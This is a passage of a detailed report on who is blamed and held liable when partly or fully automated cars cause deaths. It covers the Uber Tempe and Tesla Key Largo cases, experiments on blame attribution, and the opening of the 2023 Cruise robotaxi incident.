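The police investigation may also have influenced the Board. Kratter and Morrison claimed that the Board had relied on the Tempe detective's mistaken findings about the phone. The Board had its own streaming records and cabin video, so its conclusion did not depend on him alone. But if he misidentified the phone and the Board repeated his error, a prosecutor who read the Board's report as independent confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

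MarketBeat's *Driver in fatal Uber autonomous crash set for June trial* (2023) added to the confusion by reporting that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after the NTSB concluded that Vasquez's inattention was the main cause. Polk had in fact cleared Uber eight months before the Board issued its report. A reader would reasonably infer from the article that the Board had found Uber blameless, although most of its findings criticised the company.

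### The argument for holding Vasquez responsible

Uber's failures do not remove the case against Vasquez. She had accepted the job of watching the road, and she knew the rule about phones. Even her lawyers said that operators were not to touch their phones or watch a programme on them while in the car. She could see that the car was moving at 44 mph through a city at night, and she did not need to know about the software's one-second delay to understand that someone could step into the road. Based on the NTSB's figures, an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

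The operator's lawyers replied that she had driven the route 73 times without meeting a jaywalker, and that the detective had wrongly described the place as busy with pedestrians. The city had counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, but a nearby venue had sold 1,418 concert tickets for the night of that count, compared with 113 for the night of the crash. Other operators, however, had told the NTSB that they regularly met pedestrians away from crosswalks.

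After the sentencing, County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that Vasquez was "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets" that killed a woman. This treats the operator as a driver, as most people on the street would have. It is a sound reason for prosecuting Vasquez, but not for sparing the people who had put her in the car alone. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' objection that the indictment held only the person behind the wheel accountable and not her employer or the vehicle's designers.

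### The plea

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press, 2023). Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is in principle worse than criminal negligence, because a reckless person is aware of the risk and disregards it. But endangerment does not require a death, so Vasquez did not have to admit that she had caused Herzberg's. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether she should have been held to the standard of a driver or of a monitor.

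The court did not decide whether the offence was a felony or a misdemeanor. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) lists it as "undesignated", a status that Arizona allows for some felonies of the lowest class. Until a judge designates such an offence, the law treats it as a misdemeanor for most purposes but as a felony for a few, including the right to own a gun and the sentence for any later crime. A defendant can ask for the misdemeanor designation, and the court's instructions give better job prospects as an example of a reason. Vasquez's probation was due to end in July 2026. It is unclear whether a judge has since designated the offence.

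### The Riad case in California

A month before Vasquez's plea, a California judge sentenced another driver over a fatal crash in which the car was partly driving itself. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). He faced more than seven years in prison but received probation.

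Prosecutors had a simpler argument against Riad than against Vasquez. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Riad was legally the driver throughout, and no employer had set his duties or removed a colleague from the next seat. Experts saw the charges as a warning that other owners could be prosecuted if they left the driving to such a system. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The widow of one victim told reporters that she blamed both Riad and Tesla, and that probation was too lenient.

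## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine share the driving

In Tempe and Gardena, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but nobody at the company that built the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) had already described how this might happen. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

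### The accidents behind the idea

Elish drew the idea mainly from two accidents. One was at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room's design had misled the operators, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

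In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The correct response was to lower the nose, but the angle was by then so extreme that the stall warning had stopped, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, which Airbus had begun replacing on other aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

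Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the news broke, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. Tempe fits this pattern. The police chief who thought the crash difficult to avoid also told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but she did not rule out charges against the operator.

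Headlines show whom journalists blamed, but not whether they would have blamed the operator less if she had had less control, or how they would have judged a machine that made the same mistake. Psychologists can test this in experiments by varying how much control the human has and whether the human or the machine makes the mistake. The results would support Elish if people kept blaming a human whose control had been reduced, or blamed a machine less merely because a human was present. They would count against her if people assigned blame according to how much control each had, or judged a machine more harshly than a human for the same act.

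### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. About 4,900 Americans read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup that was supposed to watch for and correct the main driver's errors. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human with a machine backup resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can override the person driving. The researchers also included cars with two human drivers, two machine drivers, or a single driver of either kind.

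In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, as in the Tempe crash. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death. When the driver was a machine, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it.

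When only the backup erred, participants in the first two studies rated it about 60 points higher than the main driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the backup was a human or a machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2017) | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
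| 2 (2017) | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 (2016) | 389 online workers | Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 (2019) | 375 online workers | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 (2019) | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

The machine's rating also depended on whether its backup was human. In the first study, participants rated a machine main driver 68 with a machine backup and 57 with a human one, although it had made the same error. This is close to the effect Elish described.

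The direction of the result is consistent, but its size varies. Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects who took part. The national sample had a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 in the online samples whose ages the researchers recorded. Its members gave the machine about 67 points and the human about 69. Awad and Levine warned that juries would tend to absolve carmakers in such cases, but a gap of two or three points between two high ratings only weakly supports that prediction.

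### Drivers who were less able to respond

In Awad and Levine's stories, the human backup stays on course as if by choice, but real supervisors often fail because their attention has lapsed. In 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether people take this into account when assigning blame.

The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of 238. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose partly automated car drives well for a long time and then suddenly needs her to take over. She fails to, and it crashes. In one story she is paying attention. In the other four she has been distracted, for seconds or for minutes, by the car's entertainment system or by her own wandering thoughts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware she was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were.

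Participants rated a distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware than an attentive one, and the less aware they thought she was, the less able they judged her to take over. But they did not hold her less responsible for being less able. The results are consistent with a reduction of at most about 2 points in responsibility for every 10 points of lost ability. Participants held a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, and neither whether she had chosen the distraction nor how long it had lasted made a detectable difference.

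They rated the manufacturer about 56 points below Robyn and the car about 65 points below her, and neither gap narrowed when she was less able to respond. When they explained their answers, many wrote that she had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual what it required of her. Only a few mentioned that people are bad at supervising machines.

This is the best experimental support for Elish's idea, because the participants recognised that the driver had less control. But people rarely excuse someone for an inability that is her own fault, such as a drunk driver's slow reactions. The stories about mind-wandering are a fairer test, since Robyn did not choose to let her mind wander. However, participants gave similar reasons in both kinds of story, and the researchers were unsure whether participants had noticed the difference.

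### Experiments in which people blame the automation more

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues found the opposite, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. They asked people about crashes of partly automated cars, some caused by the automation and others by the human. Participants blamed the automation and its maker for the crashes it caused more than they blamed the human for the crashes he caused. They also thought victims deserved more compensation when the automation had caused the crash, whether they were injured or killed.

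In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (2024), Stojilović, Franklin, Awad and colleagues asked 2,647 people to play the investigator of a collision. The car at fault was either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car with nobody at the wheel. After a deliberately vague first description, participants gave the self-driving car 64 points of blame and the taxi driver 60. After they received five pieces of evidence, such as whether the driver or car had foreseen the crash or tried to prevent it, there was no significant difference between the two.

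The companies' scores differed far more. Participants gave the self-driving car's company 68 points and the taxi driver's company 35. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 71 and the taxi driver's driving instructor 21. So ordinary people will look for causes further back, at least when the car has no driver to blame.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people on cases in driving, medicine and war where a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

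Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors about harm involving generative AI, not cars. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company running the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

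### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams compared different things. Awad and Levine compared a human and a machine that had both erred in the same crash, while Liu's team compared crashes caused by one or the other. People could, without contradiction, react more strongly to a crash caused by a machine and still blame the human more when both had erred. Some conflict remains, because Awad and Levine found no reliable difference when only one driver erred.

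Blame also depends on the level of automation. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a study of 396 people, participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a great deal on manufacturers and the government. Research summarised in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) also links more automation to less human responsibility, partly because people think the human has less control. Participants therefore seem to make allowance when the car has visibly taken control from the human, but not when hours of uneventful supervision have reduced her ability to use the control she still has. If so, the people most exposed to unfair blame are users of partial automation and operators of test vehicles, because they can still steer.

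The severity of the crash probably explains less. *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020) varied whether the victim lived or died. Stojilović and colleagues report that its participants blamed the AI more than the human, particularly when the outcome was worse. But Liu's team found the same bias for both injuries and deaths, and the study of 396 people did not find that the effect of severity depended on the type of vehicle.

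Wording is a more likely influence, because a story that names the automation as the cause already gives readers part of the answer. Advertising can also change whom people blame. Stewart and Gallegos (2025) asked how a manufacturer's advertising would affect a potential juror's judgement of it. In one American experiment on this question, most people mainly blamed the driver, but a majority assigned extra blame to a manufacturer that had claimed its car needed no human oversight. Christopher Hart of the NTSB had raised a similar concern about the name Autopilot.

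Legal language may also affect whom people blame. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2025) registered an experiment in which 4,200 South Koreans judged traffic accidents in legal terms and 2,000 did so in everyday language. The experiment, which finished in March 2026, should show whether people judge automated vehicles differently when they imagine themselves deciding a lawsuit.

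### From online participants to police, juries and investigators

Most participants read a few sentences, answered using sliders and had nothing at stake. They knew roughly as much as someone reading the first news report or a police officer in her first hour at the scene. The experiments are therefore most informative about first impressions, which form when Elish expects the nearest human to take the blame. They do not show that police officers or prosecutors share the bias, because none of these researchers tested them.

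Jurors hear evidence for days or weeks, argue with one another and follow a judge's instructions. In Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, five short pieces of evidence were enough to close the gap between human and machine. Many participants assigned fault to the car's software, but jurors cannot, so they must assign the software's share to the company, the driver or the victim. If Nguyen and colleagues' results apply to cars, the company would not always receive all of that share.

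Legal scholars have predicted the opposite of what Awad and Levine predicted. Marchant (2020) expected jurors to be especially harsh on automated vehicles and to award punitive damages more often. Both predictions could be right, since Marchant was writing about cars that drive themselves and Awad and Levine about shared control. In one real case of shared control, the crash in Key Largo, the jury put part of the blame on Tesla, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025). The verdict does not settle the matter, because the jury might have blamed Tesla even more if the driver had been another machine.

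The best evidence on professionals comes from *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022), which tested 967 sitting American trial judges. The judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver for identical accidents, and they awarded more compensation for the same injury when the car was self-driving. Legal training evidently does not prevent people from judging machines and humans differently. But these cars had no human supervisor, so we can't infer from the result how the judges would have treated Vasquez.

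None of the participants in these experiments had an accident investigator's training, months to study a crash or access to a car's logs. The NTSB's decision to name the operator first among the causes of the Tempe crash looks like a moral crumple zone, but the convention Marc Green suspected, of naming the last failure first, would explain that decision just as well as a psychological bias would.

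### When the driver deserves the blame

The participants may have been right to rate the human and the machine differently. The difference is a bias only if both deserved the same rating, and they may not have, even when they made the same mistake, because the person understood the danger and could have chosen differently. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way.

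The objection is strong for several of the drivers in this report. The Mountain View driver knew that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier before, and he was most likely playing a game. The Tempe operator had a clear view of the road and enough time to brake. Neither fits Elish's description of someone with little control over what happened.

It is weaker against two of the experimental results. Awad and Levine's participants blamed the machine less when its partner was human, though a human's presence does not make the machine's error smaller. Participants rated each driver separately, which weakens the possible defence that a company supplying both drivers has failed twice. In Delft, participants held Robyn just as responsible when her mind had wandered as when she had chosen to play with the entertainment system, although most legal and moral traditions treat the two differently.

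Blaming the driver, even rightly, does not determine how much blame the manufacturer deserves. In most of these experiments, participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could have given both the driver and the company 100. The Delft participants rated the manufacturer low, which was reasonable given what they knew. The stories did not describe how it had designed the car, such as whether the car could have detected that Robyn was distracted or warned her sooner. An official who has only the driver's phone records may also assign the manufacturer little blame because they lack this information.

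## Key Largo, 2019: how a jury divided the fault between a driver and Tesla

The jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* heard far more than the participants in those experiments did about a manufacturer's choices. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found the driver, George McGee, 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Nobody disputed that McGee had been careless, so the jury had to decide whether Tesla had also caused the harm and how to divide the responsibility.

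### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. On the night of April 25, 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with few lights, where people often walk and park. Autopilot was on, and it limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

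Autopilot stayed engaged as long as the driver used no more than 20 percent of the accelerator's travel. McGee never exceeded that, so the car kept steering itself. The two sides disagreed about whether his pressure on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. In a later crash into a Texas family's home, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

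Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Beyond the junction, Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla drove straight through and hit the Tahoe, which struck them both.

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded a warning nor applied the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet away, and displayed a visual alert that McGee was unlikely to see because he was reaching for the floor.

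McGee told police at the scene, "I dropped my phone, and looked down," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The court's summary of the facts quotes several such admissions but gives no formal police finding on the cause. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial (Insurance Journal, 2026), which left Tesla as the only defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault.

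### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

A Florida plaintiff can prove a design defective in two ways. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe in intended or foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Neither test requires the safest possible design.

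The plaintiffs alleged three design defects. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in its motion to overturn the verdict:

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for | Cadillac already confined its system to suitable roads | Only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance did so, and that system was hands-free |
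| The car did not keep the driver attentive | Tesla recorded McGee's repeated misuse but let him carry on | Checking for hands on the wheel was normal in 2019, and only four models used cameras |
| The car detected the hazards but did not warn or brake | An alert or braking on detection would have prevented the crash or made it less severe | No 2019 car could have stopped, and McGee was pressing the accelerator |

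Tesla's strongest answer is to the third allegation. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and NHTSA had found similar limits across the industry when it investigated the Williston crash. Tesla said the software that detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features but could not control the car. Its expert also tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at night against the side of a parked vehicle, and Tesla said that even the best cars of that year could not have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The plaintiffs objected that the test cars' driver-assistance systems were switched off. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury see the night tests but excluded a daytime series at 25 mph.

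Tesla's answer on road limits is weaker. It argued that its system followed lane markings instead of maps, so confining it to mapped roads made little sense. But the car had already recognised Card Sound Road as the kind of road where it should limit its speed to 45 mph. Tesla's competitors rarely restricted their systems, but that common practice doesn't show that restrictions were impossible.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that ignoring this could cause death. McGee had never read the manual. In Florida that would normally defeat the claim, because better wording cannot help someone who does not read it. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had made the manual hard to reach by putting it on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left that question to the jury. She also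 held that messages on the display, such as the one telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the danger.

McGee's understanding of the car helped both sides' arguments. He knew he was responsible for driving and that the car would not stop for signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. There was no evidence that McGee heard this, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

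Bloom dismissed two other claims before trial. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, so they could not show a manufacturing defect. Their negligent misrepresentation claim also failed because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said.

### Three tests of causation

A manufacturer is liable for a defect only if the defect caused the injury. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause and asked Bloom to rule in its favour without a trial. In June 2025 she refused to do so for the design and warning claims. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her ruling established only what a jury could reasonably find.

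Under the *but-for test*, a defect is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. McGee's inattention easily meets this test, since he would have stopped if he had been watching the road. Tesla's conduct is harder to judge. If Autopilot had refused to operate on Card Sound Road, McGee might still have reached for his phone. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, acknowledged this, and Moore agreed that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. They argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. A driver would plausibly hesitate to reach for the floor at 62 mph if nothing else were steering, but Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

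The plaintiffs had to show only that causation was more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent.

McGee's history with the car helped the plaintiffs. In three months, Tesla's software had locked him out of Autosteer 23 times for inattention, which the court called "strikeouts". He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Moore thought Tesla should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. Under that rule, McGee would quite possibly have been steering the car himself that night, though he might still have reached for the phone on the floor.

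Tesla replied that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and took this as proof that he was in control. The same fact supports the NTSB's finding after Williston that hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention.

Florida also applies a *substantial factor test*. The defect must have contributed substantially to the injury, which rules out trivial but-for causes such as Tesla's sale of the car to McGee. Bloom, quoting a Florida Supreme Court decision, noted that a proximate cause need not be "the exclusive or even the primary cause", so both McGee and Tesla could be proximate causes.

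The remaining question was whether McGee's negligence was foreseeable. Someone else's later negligence can be a *superseding cause* if it was too unusual to foresee, and a superseding cause relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's conduct would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to qualify, and that a driver distracted by a phone is none of those. Tesla cited Florida cases in which manufacturers escaped liability because someone had intentionally misused a product, or because the product had merely given someone an opportunity to be careless.

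Those cases make sense for an ordinary car, whose maker cannot be responsible for everything its customers do, but they fit less well when the alleged defect is in a system meant to detect carelessness. If a driver's inattention always broke the chain of causation, no manufacturer could be liable for a faulty driver monitor. Tesla could also hardly call McGee's inattention unforeseeable when its own software had recorded 23 strikeouts.

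### Who held the crash data

Much of the plaintiffs' case depended on an *augmented video*, footage from the car's camera marked with what the software had identified. The video supported their argument that the car had detected the Tahoe and Angulo but had not acted. At Williston, by contrast, the logs contained no sign that the car had identified the truck.

The plaintiffs struggled to get the data. According to another order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla told them it did not have the car's two main computers, which it believed the Florida Highway Patrol was holding. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any further call logs and augmented video that existed. The parties could not agree on the wording of a written order and were back in court in May. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs eventually hired a forensic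 expert, who recovered evidence Tesla had repeatedly denied having.

A Tesla software manager testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he could not explain how or why, according to a summary of Law360's trial coverage. The plaintiffs' lawyers presented the missing data to the jury as a cover-up. Tesla complained afterwards that Bloom had already rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the missing data had not harmed the plaintiffs' case. If Tesla described her ruling correctly, the company mishandled the evidence, but the plaintiffs did not establish that Tesla had hidden it deliberately.

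Some coverage appears to have made Tesla's conduct in the Key Largo case look worse by confusing it with another lawsuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but the sanctions described in CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) arose from a different crash, near Coral Gables in 2021.

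An officer who relied on McGee's statements would have accurately described what McGee did but could not have known what the car had detected. Evidence of what it detected can be lost with the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until someone has established what happened.

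### From percentages to dollars

An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that case had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen the car or accepted its warnings. Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

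The jury first valued the harm, regardless of who had caused it. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that it awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million. Angulo's damages were $70 million. Under comparative fault, Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of these *compensatory damages*:

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
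| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The remaining $86.4 million was McGee's share. Because he had already settled, the verdict did not determine what he paid.

The jury then added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $242.6 million

The jury imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone, so the percentages of fault do not apply to them. Tesla therefore owes about 74 percent of the $329 million in total damages, although the jury assigned it a third of the fault. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company's share of responsibility for a harm is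 separate from the seriousness of its misconduct. A manufacturer could be only 10 percent responsible for a death and still have knowingly ignored a lethal danger.

The stronger objection is that Tesla's conduct was not serious enough for punitive damages. In cases about car design, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a state appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over the Delray Beach crash, finding that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom thought the evidence in *Benavides* was fuller, because it showed that Tesla knew of the danger, that another carmaker had avoided it, and that Tesla could have too. Although federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil damages suits, she relied partly on its 2017 recommendation that Tesla confine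 Autopilot to suitable roads as evidence of what the company had known.

### The appeal

In August 2025 Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that evidence about the missing data, Musk's statements and dissimilar crashes had inflamed the jury, which had valued Angulo's injuries at $16 million more than the plaintiffs requested. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

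Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups also filed in support, objecting to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The case was still pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

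If the appeals court upholds Tesla's liability, the amount Tesla owes will depend largely on Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Tesla and the states argue that the cap should be based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it is based on the full $129 million instead, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages in this case to the amount of its compensatory share.

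| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

### Percentages and ordered lists

The NTSB published no report on Key Largo, but it did issue a statement on a Tesla crash in Delray Beach less than two months earlier. The Board named the truck driver first, then the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot, and listed failures by Tesla and NHTSA as contributing factors.

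The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design had helped to produce McGee's inattention, so that one cause worked partly through the other. The words "due to" can express that relationship, but percentages cannot. The verdict form recorded the two causes as separate shares adding up to 100. It had no share for NHTSA, and adding one would have reduced somebody else's, whereas the Board can add a cause to its list without reducing the others.

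A percentage shows the size of each party's share of responsibility, while the order of the Board's list only suggests it. A reader of the Delray Beach statement cannot tell whether Tesla's contribution was nearly as important as the driver's or far less so. The Key Largo jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, which made McGee about twice as responsible. The figure is less precise than it looks, because no formula leads from the evidence to that number, and another jury might have chosen 15 or 50.

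The number also doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the unrestricted roads, the weak monitoring, the lack of braking or the warnings. This matters legally because Tesla argues that it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence. It also makes the verdict a poor guide for engineers, who can't tell from it which change would have made the car acceptable. The NTSB recommends specific changes, but Tesla was free to ignore its recommendations and largely did.

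### Proposals to change the rules

The plaintiffs needed expert witnesses, years of argument over data and a theory of how software affects attention. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have proposed a simpler approach for automated driving. They would treat the "computer driver" as owing other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible when the computer drives negligently. A court could ask whether a careful human would have driven that way, without examining the design of the software. If a robotaxi ran a stop sign and hit someone, the case would resemble an ordinary traffic claim.

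A duty of care for computers would be difficult to apply to Key Largo because the driving was shared. Autopilot was steering, but McGee controlled the speed and was responsible for stopping at signs. If the law had judged the computer as a full driver, Tesla would have been negligent for failing to do something it had told McGee to do himself. If the law had treated McGee as the only driver, the computer would have owed no duty, and the plaintiffs would still have had to prove a defect. Such a duty therefore needs a further rule for shared driving, including when a distracted human becomes responsible again. It would also do little to replace the argument about monitoring, which concerned how Tesla supervised McGee, not how the car drove.

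Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who predicted that juries would be harsh on automated vehicles, worries that liability could delay technology that saves lives. If a system prevented 100 deaths a year and caused ten, the manufacturer might have to pay for the ten without being paid for the 100, so it might reasonably decide not to sell the system. Tesla made a similar argument after the verdict, warning that carmakers would abandon safety features if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused one.

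The argument is sound if the system saves more lives than it takes and if every crash leads to liability. Neither condition was established in *Benavides*. The evidence that Autopilot had reduced crashes was weak, and the plaintiffs had to prove a defect as well as an injury. Two of the changes they wanted, tighter limits on where Autopilot worked and better monitoring, would have left it available on the roads Tesla had designed it for. Marchant's concern applies more strongly to the third change, automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which could have caused false alarms and new collisions.

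Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems more directly and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, Electrek reported. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

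## San Francisco, 2023: the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

All the crashes described so far had a person at the wheel of the automated car. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled. A Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside then hit her, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise was majority-owned by General Motors (GM).

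Most of the public evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities afterwards. Cruise (2024) released both that January, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

### Four stages in twelve seconds

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent measured what followed from the moment the robotaxi touched her:

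| Stage | Time | What happened | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collision | 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane | The Nissan driver's failure to yield, and her crossing against the signal |
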